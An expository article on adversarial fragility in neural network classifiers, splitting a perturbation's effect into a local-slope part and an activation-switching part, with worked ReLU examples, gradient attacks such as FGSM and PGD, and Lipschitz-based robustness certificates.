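# Lipschitz vulnerability and activation-switching vulnerability as two sources of adversarial fragility in neural networks

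## How a small perturbation changes a classifier's decision

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to change a classifier's decision. The usual example is an image classifier, a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker with access to the network's parameters can usually change the label with a perturbation too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and it persists. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard network labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but none of them once an attacker may shift each pixel value by about 3% of its range.

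A small perturbation can change a classifier's decision in two ways. The network's output may already be steep at the input, so that a short step in the right direction changes it a lot. This is called Lipschitz vulnerability here. In activation-switching vulnerability, the output may be fairly flat at the input, but the perturbation switches some of the network's internal units on or off, which moves the input onto a steeper piece of the function. Neither name is standard, and the literature has several others for each idea.

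### Scores, margins and the size of a perturbation

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. If a network gives "cat" 7.1 and "dog" 5.0, the margin of cat over dog is 2.1. The decision changes when a competing class's score equals or exceeds that of the predicted class (*Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, 2021), which means the margin between them has fallen to zero or below. Each competing class has its own margin, and an attacker needs to reduce only one of them to zero.

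The gradient of the margin with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin changes when only that value changes. The network's parameters stay fixed here, unlike in training, which uses gradients with respect to the parameters while the data stay fixed. The norm (overall size) of the input gradient at the unperturbed input is the local slope.

Two measures of a perturbation's size are common in the literature. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Most experiments fix a budget, ε, and allow every perturbation whose norm is at most ε. Salvatore and colleagues call an L-infinity budget of 8/255 the most common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from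 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker change each value by up to 8 levels. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a leaderboard for defences, includes models trained against that budget and others trained against an L2 budget of 0.5.

These budgets allow different perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But that L2 budget lets the attacker change a single value by half its range. The choice of budget also changes how steepness is measured. To first order, the largest drop in margin under an L2 budget is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length, while under an L-infinity budget it is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

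### ReLU networks as patchworks of affine pieces

Most of the theory concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a value z, and outputs max(z, 0). When z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z; when z is negative, the unit is off and outputs zero. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) represents the state of all the units for a given input as a string of ones and zeros, called the activation pattern.

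As long as the input moves without changing the activation pattern, each unit that is on outputs its weighted sum and each unit that is off outputs zero, so the layers collapse into a single affine function, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Each unit's on-or-off condition adds one linear inequality, so every region is a polyhedron, and together the regions tile the input space. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) notes that all the class scores share the same regions, so the margin, which is the difference between two scores, is also affine on each region. The margin is continuous across the border between two regions, but its gradient can jump.

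Definitions of a linear region differ slightly. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) defines it by the set of active units, as above, and notes that two neighbouring regions may have the same affine function. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* uses "activation region" for the set of inputs with one activation pattern and allows a linear region to contain several activation regions. The difference matters to anyone using the number of switches to measure fragility, because a crossing, the point on a path where one unit switches, may leave the slope almost unchanged. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis of trained networks in which many regions had similar affine functions.

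A made-up margin with one input value and one ReLU shows how a crossing can matter:

$$m(x) = 2 - x - 10\max(x-1,\,0).$$

At x = 0.9 the unit is off, the margin is 1.1 and the local slope is 1. If the slope stayed at 1, x would have to increase by 1.1 to change the decision. But the unit switches on at x = 1, which raises the slope to 11, and the margin reaches zero at about x = 1.09, after an increase of 0.19. A second classifier, with margin 11 − 11x and no unit, also has a margin of 1.1 at x = 0.9, but its slope is 11 from the start, so its margin reaches zero after an increase of 0.1. Both classifiers are fragile at x = 0.9, the first because a unit switches on nearby and the second because its slope is steep.

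### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a stated set, so that for any two points u and v in the set

$$|m(u)-m(v)| \le K\,\lVert u-v\rVert .$$

The Lipschitz constant is global if the set contains all inputs and local if the set is a ball around one input. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that for a differentiable function on a convex domain, the constant equals the largest gradient norm in the domain. A ReLU network has no gradient at a point where a unit switches on or off, but the slopes on either side can be used instead.

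A Lipschitz constant can therefore differ greatly from the local slope. In the first made-up example, the local Lipschitz constant on a ball of radius 0.05 around x = 0.9 is 1, because the ball contains no switch. On a ball of radius 0.2, it is 11. The global constant is 11 in both examples, although their margins fail for different reasons. We therefore cannot tell from a large Lipschitz constant whether the function is steep at the input or beyond a switch. Despite its name, Lipschitz vulnerability refers only to the slope at the input.

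Published terms separate slope from switching to varying degrees. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) attribute adversarial fragility to the "non-Lipschitzness" of typical networks, meaning that small changes in the input can produce large changes in the network's internal features. This covers both sources. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) ties fragility to gradient norms, which is closer to describing the slope alone. "ReLU-stability" is one term for whether the activation pattern stays the same under a perturbation. Other authors describe switching in terms of non-linearity, curvature or activation flips.

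### How the dispute began

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation, measured by L2 norm, that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label while keeping the pixel values legal. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) made one small network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made it misclassify 5% of images.

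"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively attributes adversarial examples to non-linearity. It calls the network's mapping "fairly discontinuous", describes adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", and suggests that these might lie densely among ordinary inputs, as the rational numbers do among the reals. It does not test this explanation. The paper also contains an early form of the slope account. It bounds the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network, with values from 2.75 to 11. Multiplying the eight layers' bounds gives a bound of nearly 800,000 for the whole network. The paper notes that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small enough one would rule them out.

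In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. They took earlier explanations to blame "extreme nonlinearity" instead. In an input with thousands of values, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum, so even a purely linear classifier is open to attack. The 2013 results already supported this view, since the perturbations needed to fool a linear classifier on MNIST were 0.062, hardly larger than those for the multi-layer network. Goodfellow and colleagues added that designers choose ReLUs and similar units because near-linear behaviour makes networks easier to train.

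To test the idea they built an attack that treats the network as if it were linear, the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on the true label, and then moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs only one gradient computation to find a perturbation. If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the L-infinity budget would raise it more. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of test images and a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) misclassify 89.4%. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a much larger network, gave to a photograph.

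"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares the mistakes different models make. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both erred on the same adversarial image, the linear classifier picked the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a particular point, the figure was 54.3%. The linear classifier's high agreement is hard to explain if adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets peculiar to each network. It fits better with networks having learnt something close to a common linear rule.

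The success of FGSM shows that the gradient at the clean input points in a harmful direction, but not that the margin fell at the rate the gradient predicted, because the same step may have crossed into steeper regions on the way. It is therefore weaker support for a purely linear account than it seems. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" plots the class scores along the FGSM direction and describes them as "conspicuously piecewise linear". A purely linear account leaves out the bends between the pieces.

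*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed the linear explanation on the grounds that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) still called the question "a hot topic of debate". Salvatore and colleagues list other kinds of explanation alongside local linearity, such as reliance on features that predict the label but are easy to disturb, or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. These concern why training produces fragile functions, and any of them could be true however a perturbation reduces the margin at a particular input.

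### From one gradient step to many

If the slope changes along the way, an attacker does better to recompute the gradient as it goes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated the FGSM step, changing each pixel value by one level out of 255 at a time and clipping the result to stay within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the version that became standard, starts from a random point inside the allowed set, takes a small gradient-sign step, projects the result back into the set if it has left, and repeats with a fresh gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that PGD is the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation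 Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Comparing FGSM with PGD roughly indicates how far the gradient at the clean input can be trusted. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and tested it with a budget of 8 levels per pixel value. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The extra gradients therefore changed the outcome for roughly one image in ten. Switching may not explain the whole gap, because the loss is itself a curved function of the class scores and its gradient can change direction even when no unit switches. For smaller budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

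They also found that some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. Under a purely linear account, these perturbations should have lowered the loss. Larger perturbations were also less aligned with the clean gradient.

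## Splitting the change in output into slope and switching

Suppose an attacker moves an input from x to x + d along a straight line. After a fraction t of the journey the input is x + td, and the margin m is changing at the rate ∇m(x + td)·d. Here ∇m is the margin's gradient, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Adding up this rate over the whole line gives the total change in margin:

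$$m(x+d)-m(x)=\int_0^1 \nabla m(x+td)\cdot d\;dt .$$

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, wrote the change in each class score this way and derived a robustness guarantee from it. Their next step replaces the gradients on the line with the largest gradient norm anywhere in a ball around x. That is enough for a guarantee, but it loses track of whether the steepness lies at x or further along. Comparing every gradient on the line with the gradient at x keeps the two apart:

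$$m(x+d)-m(x)=\underbrace{\nabla m(x)\cdot d}_{\text{slope part}}+\underbrace{\int_0^1\big(\nabla m(x+td)-\nabla m(x)\big)\cdot d\;dt}_{\text{switching part}} .$$

The slope part is the change in margin that would occur if the gradient kept its value at x throughout the perturbation. The switching part is the rest of the change. In a ReLU network, it comes only from units that switch on or off, because the gradient is constant between switches. The equation is an identity, so it holds for perturbations of any size.

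The decision changes once the two parts add up to −m(x) or less. If the slope part causes this drop, the input has Lipschitz vulnerability, and if the switching part causes it, the input has activation-switching vulnerability. The two parts can also have opposite signs, so that one partly offsets the other. If the margin is 1, a slope part of −1.5 alone would lower it to −0.5, but adding a switching part of +0.5 puts the input exactly on the decision boundary. Both parts are calculated starting from the clean input, and their sizes would differ if the split started from the perturbed one.

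Hein and Andriushchenko assumed that the classifier's gradient varies continuously, which rules out ReLU networks. Traoré (2026), in *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields*, proved a result that justifies the formula without that assumption. For any continuous function made of finitely many smooth pieces, the rate of change along a path equals the current piece's gradient times the path's velocity at almost every moment, and the exceptions are too few to affect the integral. A path may run along the border between two linear regions, where the margin may have no gradient. The two affine functions agree on the border, so their gradients give the same rate of change along the path and either gradient can be used. Software also has to assign a slope to a ReLU at exactly zero, usually 0. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) shows that the chain rule holds whichever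 value is chosen.

The closest published precedent for the split is an inequality in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019). For a loss ℓ and any perturbation d within a budget ε,

$$|\ell(x+d)-\ell(x)|\le|\nabla \ell(x)\cdot d|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x),$$

where γ is the largest error that the linear prediction makes anywhere within the budget. The perturbation with the largest error need not be the one the attacker uses, and the absolute values hide whether the error helped the attacker. The loss's own curvature also adds to γ, even if no unit switches. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, use a different limit on the error: the length of the perturbation times the largest change in gradient within that distance of x. Applied to the margin, this caps the switching part, but it does not identify the units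 responsible.

### What one crossing contributes

The mechanism is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) writes the slope of such a network, for a given activation pattern θ, as the matrix product

$$W^{(2)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\theta)\,W^{(1)},$$

where W⁽¹⁾ holds the weights from the input to the hidden units, and W⁽²⁾ holds the weights from those units to the output. A crossing flips one of the ones and zeros in θ, which adds or removes one unit's share of the gradient.

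Let v be the rate at which the unit's input changes along the path, and let a be the change in the margin when the unit's output increases by 1. If the unit turns on, its input is rising, so its output goes from staying at zero to rising at rate v, and the margin's rate of change shifts by a|v|. If the unit turns off, its input is falling, so its output goes from falling at rate |v| to staying at zero. This also increases the output's rate of change by |v|, so the margin's rate again shifts by a|v|. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) derives the same symmetry for a unit with a single input and weight w, whose second derivative is a spike of size |w| at the switching point, whatever the sign of w.

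A crossing at fraction t of the path affects only the remaining fraction, 1 − t. Its contribution to the change in margin is therefore (1 − t)·a·|v|, and adding up all the crossings gives

$$\text{switching part}=\sum_k (1-t_k)\,a_k\,|v_k| .$$

The formula also holds for deeper networks, where v depends on which units in earlier layers are on at the crossing and a depends on which units in later layers are on. Bartlett and colleagues split the difference between the gradients at two inputs into one term per layer. Each term is the product of the map from the input to that layer, the change in the layer's on-or-off states, and the gradient from the layer to the output. If the two inputs lie just either side of a single crossing, only the term for the switching unit's layer is nonzero, and it reduces to that unit's a and v. A unit that feeds only units that are off has a sensitivity of zero,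 so its crossing doesn't affect the output. A first-layer unit can switch at most once on a straight path because its input changes at a constant rate, but a deeper unit can switch back and forth, and each crossing adds a term to the formula.

Neither 1 − t nor |v| can be negative, so the contribution has the same sign as a. A crossing therefore lowers the margin, relative to the prediction from the gradient before the crossing, only when a is negative, meaning that the unit's output counts against the predicted class.

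A unit can make the margin lower than the starting slope predicts by turning on or by turning off. The one-dimensional margin from earlier, m(x) = 2 − x − 10·max(x − 1, 0), shows both cases. From x = 0.9, the decision boundary is about 0.191 away, so the slope part is about −0.19. The unit turns on 52% of the way there, with a = −10 and |v| = 0.191, and contributes about −0.91. Together they cancel the starting margin of 1.1, and the crossing accounts for 83% of the fall. At x = 1.05, the unit is on and the margin is 0.45. The slope there predicts a gain of 1.65 from moving left by 0.15, but the unit turns off a third of the way along and contributes (2/3)·(−10)·0.15 = −1. The margin rises by only 0.65 because the unit's falling output stops raising it once that output reaches zero.

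The sensitivity also depends on the competing class. For example, switching on a unit that responds to whiskers might raise the margin of "cat" over "truck" but slightly lower the margin of "cat" over "dog".

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, study a type of network in which no crossing can lower the margin of one chosen class. All the weights that connect one hidden layer to the next, or the last hidden layer to the output, are zero or positive, so no unit's sensitivity is negative. The score g is then a convex function, which never dips below its tangent plane, and the slope part is already the worst that can happen. In the simplest version, where the input goes straight into the convex network, an input with positive score g(x) keeps its label under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

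$$\frac{g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_2}.$$

Activation-switching vulnerability is impossible for that class. The other class has margin −g, so every sensitivity changes sign, and every crossing lowers the margin or leaves it unchanged. Pfrommer and colleagues accept this asymmetry because many real attackers push in only one direction. A spammer, for example, wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no interest in the reverse.

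In ordinary networks the sensitivities have mixed signs, so the contributions partly cancel. This is a second reason why the number of crossings is a poor guide to fragility. Hundreds of crossings along a path may have almost no net effect, while a single crossing may remove the whole margin.

The sum can be computed exactly. If a unit's input goes from Q to R along a stretch where no earlier unit switches, it crosses zero at the fraction −Q/(R − Q) of that stretch, provided this fraction lies between 0 and 1. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* applies this rule layer by layer to find every crossing on a line. The gradient is constant between crossings, so the integral reduces to a finite sum. Max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, adds a crossing wherever a different value becomes the largest.

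The amount of computation depends on the number of pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* used the method to compute integrated gradients, which attribute a network's output to its input features by integrating the gradient along a line. On lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 photographs, the exact sum took an average of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 gradients in three networks. Evenly spaced samples with the trapezoidal rule came within 5% of the exact answer after about 92, 92 and 223 gradients. These last figures exclude images that needed more than 1,000 gradients. An adversarial perturbation is far shorter than a line from a black image, so it should usually cross fewer borders.

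### Why a crossing bends the output but does not make it jump

A ReLU network's output is continuous at a crossing, and only its gradient jumps. When a ReLU turns on, its output rises continuously from zero. The rest of the network preserves this continuity because it is built from weighted sums and compositions of continuous functions.

Because of the factor 1 − t, a crossing at the end of the path contributes nothing, so the attacker must continue past a crossing to gain from it. In the one-dimensional example, the unit adds a slope of 10 and the perturbation travels about 0.091 beyond the switch, so the margin falls by an extra 0.91. A short perturbation can therefore reduce the margin a lot through a crossing only if the function beyond it is very steep. A ReLU network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, so it is continuous, although Szegedy and colleagues' phrase "fairly discontinuous"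 does convey how abruptly its output can change.

For the output itself to jump, some part of the network must change its value by a finite amount at a threshold. A binarised unit does this by outputting −1 or +1 and nothing in between. So do the units of spiking networks, which send a pulse when an internal potential reaches a threshold and otherwise stay silent, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. If the network is affine between crossings, the split then needs an extra sum:

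$$m(x+d)-m(x)=\nabla m(x)\cdot d+\sum_k J_k+\sum_k(1-t_k)\,\Delta_k ,$$

where J is the jump in margin at a crossing and Δ is the change there in the margin's rate of change along the path. For a ReLU, J is zero and Δ is a|v|. The jump has no factor of 1 − t, so it arrives in full however little of the path remains.

Hard thresholds also change the sign rule. If a step unit feeds the output directly and counts against the predicted class, it lowers the margin when it turns on and raises it when it turns off. A ReLU with negative sensitivity lowers the margin in both cases. If every hidden unit has a hard threshold and the input reaches the output only through those units, the margin is constant between threshold crossings, so the local slope is zero almost everywhere. Every adversarial perturbation then works by switching, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists unless the margin never changes.

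Some networks are discontinuous by design. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) replaced ReLUs with a rule that keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A value that drops out of the top k can fall to zero from well above it, so the output jumps. They did this to make the gradient useless to an attacker. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that even small input changes drastically alter the activation patterns and cause large jumps in the predictions. It cites earlier work that regards hiding the gradient in this way as a fundamental flaw. A gradient attack may fail against such a network even though there are adversarial examples close to the input.

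Top-k selection also occurs in large language and vision models that use a mixture of experts. A small router scores subnetworks called experts and sends each input only to the k with the highest scores. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens where scores tie. When the k-th and (k+1)-th scores are equal, an arbitrarily small change in the input can swap one expert for the other. The router weights each selected expert's output according to its score, so the two tied experts would receive the same weight, and the output jumps by that weight times the difference between their outputs.

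Although tied inputs take up no volume, inputs near a tie do, and Tran Huu and colleagues proved that most of this volume lies near simple ties between two experts. They also showed that an input modelled as drifting at random first leaves its region through a simple tie with probability one. An attacker chooses a direction, so this result is only indirect evidence about adversarial perturbations. The paper also proposes blending in the experts close to a tie, which makes the output continuous again.

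The practical effect of these jumps is less clear. *L2R* (2026) measured how often a router kept its top expert when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 was added to its inputs. An ordinary linear router did so 97.4% of the time. A router that compared inputs and experts in a compressed space, with no limit on the size of the scores, did so 67.3% of the time, and a different scoring rule raised this to 98.5%. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (2022) found that trained models often had stable routers, and that changes in routing did not reduce accuracy much. These findings suggest that a discontinuous output need not be fragile, but the noise in *L2R* was random, and a chosen perturbation of the same size could have a larger effect.

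### Smooth activations

Many current networks use smooth activation functions, which have no single point at which a unit switches. One of the most common is GELU, which multiplies a unit's input y by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. It resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. For a margin with continuous second derivatives, the sum over crossings becomes an integral:

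$$\text{switching part}=\int_0^1(1-t)\;d^{\top}H(x+td)\,d\;dt ,$$

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the margin's second derivatives. The quantity dᵀHd tells how fast the margin's rate of change is itself changing along the path. A bend early on affects more of the remaining journey than a late one, hence the same factor 1 − t.

The connection with the ReLU formula is close. In a network of weighted sums and activations σ applied to each unit separately, the curvature along the path is a sum over units:

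$$d^{\top}H\,d=\sum_i a_i\,\sigma''(z_i)\,v_i^2 ,$$

where z is the unit's input and σ'' measures how sharply the activation bends there. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) describes a version of GELU with an adjustable sharpness β that tends to a ReLU as β grows. The bend becomes narrower and taller, but the area under σ'' stays at 1. A unit whose input moves at rate v passes through the bend in a time proportional to 1/|v|, so the factor v² leaves a total of a|v|. In the limit, the whole of this lands at the single moment of the crossing.

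The sign rule holds only approximately for GELU. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives GELU's second derivative as (2 − y²) times the standard normal density. This peaks at about 0.80 when y = 0, turns negative once y is more than √2 from zero, and reaches its lowest value, about −0.11, at y = ±2. It integrates to 1, with about +1.26 coming from between −√2 and √2 and about −0.13 from each side. A unit with negative sensitivity whose input covers the whole range still lowers the margin below the linear prediction, as a ReLU would. If its input moves only from 1.5 to 3, it raises the margin slightly above that prediction. The sign rule holds exactly for softplus, another smoothed ReLU, because its second derivative is positive everywhere.

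In transformers, attention and normalisation layers also make the margin nonlinear, so the integral includes some curvature that does not come from units turning on or off. The split into a slope part and a remainder is still exact, but "switching" describes the remainder less accurately than in a ReLU network.

Applying the Hessian formula to a ReLU network with only ordinary second derivatives gives the wrong answer. As *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out, the second derivatives of such a network are zero, so methods based on the Hessian detect no interactions between input features. The formula would likewise give a switching part of zero, even on a path with many crossings. The missing contributions come from spikes at the crossings, where the ordinary second derivative does not exist. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a generalised Hessian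 that includes these spikes is well defined inside an integral, and the formula uses it only there.

A common workaround is to smooth the network first. *Explaining Explanations* replaces each ReLU with a softplus, and *SmoothHess* (2023) takes the Hessian of the network's output after averaging it over Gaussian noise. Both methods describe a slightly different function from the original, and a closer substitute is harder to handle. For a one-layer softplus network, *Explaining Explanations* gives an upper bound on the number of points needed for a given accuracy, and this bound grows with the square of the sharpness β. Katende (2025), in *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning*, proves for a single unit that the loss's curvature must grow without limit as the substitute approaches a ReLU. The proof concerns changes to the parameters, but the second derivative with respect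 to the input sharpens in the same way. The sum over crossings is simpler for a ReLU network and needs no smoothing.

### Two inputs with the same Lipschitz constant

A small network with two input values and two ReLUs puts both sources side by side. Its margin is

$$m(x_1,x_2)=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2-1).$$

Near the origin, the unit with input x₁ is on. The unit with input x₂ turns on when x₂ exceeds 0.1, and then lowers the margin by 30 times any further increase in x₂.

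At input A = (0, 0), the x₂ unit is off, the margin is 1, the gradient is (−1, 0) and the local slope is 1. Raising x₂ by 0.133 brings the margin to zero. The gradient has no x₂ entry, so the slope part is zero. The x₂ unit switches on three quarters of the way along, with a = −3 and |v| = 1.33, and contributes (1/4)·(−3)·1.33 = −1, which is the entire fall in the margin. The shortest perturbation tilts slightly towards x₁, but the slope part still supplies less than half a percent of the fall. The cap that Bartlett and colleagues use would allow the switching part to reach 4 in size here, because it applies the full change in gradient, 30, to the whole length of 0.133, when the change actually applies only to the last quarter.

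At input B = (0, 0.12), the x₂ unit is already on. The margin is 0.4, the gradient is (−1, −30) and the local slope is about 30. Moving x₂ up by 0.0133 reaches the decision boundary without switching any unit on or off, so the entire change in output comes from the slope part.

The split between slope and switching depends on both the input and the perturbation. The perturbations below all end on the decision boundary, and the three that start from A cause the same fall in margin but divide it differently.

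| Start | Change in (x₁, x₂) | L2 length | Slope part | Switching part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A | (0.4, 0.12) | 0.418 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| A | (0, 0.133) | 0.133 | 0 | −1 |
| B | (0, 0.0133) | 0.0133 | −0.4 | 0 |

An input's fragility depends on its shortest successful perturbations, so it makes sense to classify the input by those. By that standard, A has activation-switching vulnerability and B has Lipschitz vulnerability. Moving A along its own gradient also succeeds, but requires a perturbation more than seven times as long.

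An attacker who relies on gradients could easily miss the weakness at A. *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024) identifies the general problem that input gradients cannot predict how the activation pattern will change, even locally. Suppose the attacker may change each value by up to 0.14. FGSM at A moves only x₁, which leaves a margin of 0.86. The gradient with respect to x₂ is zero wherever x₂ is below 0.1, so PGD succeeds only if its random start puts x₂ above 0.1, which happens one time in seven. At B, a single FGSM step of 0.0133 succeeds.

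A small stability radius, the distance from an input to the nearest switch, also does not identify the source of fragility. The radius is 0.1 at A and 0.02 at B, yet B's fragility has nothing to do with switching. The decision boundary is even closer to B than the nearest switch is.

The local Lipschitz constant does not distinguish A from B either if it is computed over a ball large enough to reach past the switch. A ball of radius 0.15 around either input includes points where both units are on, so both constants are √901, or about 30. With a radius below 0.1, the constant at A drops to 1, while the constant at B stays at about 30 no matter how small the ball is.

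## Robustness guarantees from slopes and from stable activations

A Lipschitz constant does not identify the source of an input's fragility, but it can rule out every small adversarial perturbation at once. If the margin m has Lipschitz constant K, a perturbation d lowers it by at most K times the length of d:

$$m(x+d)\ge m(x)-K\,\lVert d\rVert .$$

The decision therefore cannot change if d is shorter than m(x)/K. With several competing classes, the guaranteed distance is the smallest such ratio. Researchers call this guarantee a certificate, and it holds against every attack within that distance, including attacks not yet invented.

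The two-unit network with inputs A and B has a global Lipschitz constant of √901, or about 30. The margin is 1 at A and 0.4 at B, so the guaranteed distances are 0.033 and 0.0133. At B, the shortest adversarial perturbation is exactly as long as the guaranteed distance, because the function is at its steepest from the start. At A, the shortest adversarial perturbation is 0.133, four times the guaranteed distance. The formula assumes a slope of 30 along the whole perturbation, but the function is that steep only after the activation switches.

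Guarantees of this kind can be strong in principle. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) considered a two-class dataset in which examples of different classes are more than a distance c apart. They constructed a function with Lipschitz constant 2/c that labels every example correctly, even under any perturbation shorter than c/2. The function is 1 or −1 at each example and returns linearly to zero over a distance of c/2. For 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest image of another class is at least 0.392 away in the L-infinity norm. Half of that distance is about six times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. They expect the function to do badly on new images, so it is not a practical classifier, but it shows that the distances between classes leave room for much stronger guarantees than existing methods had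 achieved.

### Multiplying layer norms

To use the rule, one needs a number that is certain to be at least K. The simplest method bounds each layer separately. As Luo and colleagues set out in their survey, the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the matrix norm ‖W‖. Under the L2 norm, this is the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Under the L-infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A ReLU has a constant of 1, so for a network with n layers

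$$K\le\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert\cdots\lVert W_n\rVert .$$

An overestimate of K leaves the guarantee valid but shrinks the distance it covers. Szegedy and colleagues' bound for AlexNet is nearly 800,000, so even a margin of 8 would guarantee a distance of only about 0.00001.

Part of the looseness has nothing to do with activations. The product assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely so. The rest comes from ignoring which units can be on together. Huster and colleagues illustrate this with the absolute value function, which a network can compute with two units:

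$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere, so the Lipschitz constant is 1. Under the L-infinity norm, the first layer's matrix has norm 1, but the output layer's has norm 2 because it adds the outputs of both units. The product of these norms is 2, which would be the Lipschitz constant if both units could push the output in the same direction at once, but one is always off when the other is on.

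Huster and colleagues proved that no choice of weights lets a ReLU network compute |x| with a product of L-infinity norms below 2. Their proof uses intrinsic variability, which is the sum of the absolute changes in a function's slope along a straight line through the input space, plus the absolute slopes at the line's two far ends. For a network whose norms multiply to k, the intrinsic variability is at most 2k along any line, with distance measured in the L-infinity norm. The slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero and has size 1 at each end, so its intrinsic variability is 4 and k must be at least 2.

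The slope of a ReLU network changes only at crossings, so this theorem limits the total size of the slope changes along a line, even where later changes undo earlier ones. The true Lipschitz constant limits only how steep the function is at any one point. The difference between these two quantities grows with the number of bends. A zigzag with ten bends, whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but an intrinsic variability of 22. Any ReLU network that computes it has a product bound of at least 11, so its guarantee is at most one eleventh of what the true constant would give. A sine wave also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but ReLU networks cannot approximate it to arbitrary accuracy along the whole line under any finite limit on the product bound.

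Penalizing the product during training therefore discourages harmless bends as well as steep slopes. Huster and colleagues tried such a penalty on an MNIST network with 500 hidden units. The certified distances grew at first, but heavier penalties reduced accuracy and eventually stopped improving the guarantees. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the network could not represent the required functions, rather than that it had overfitted.

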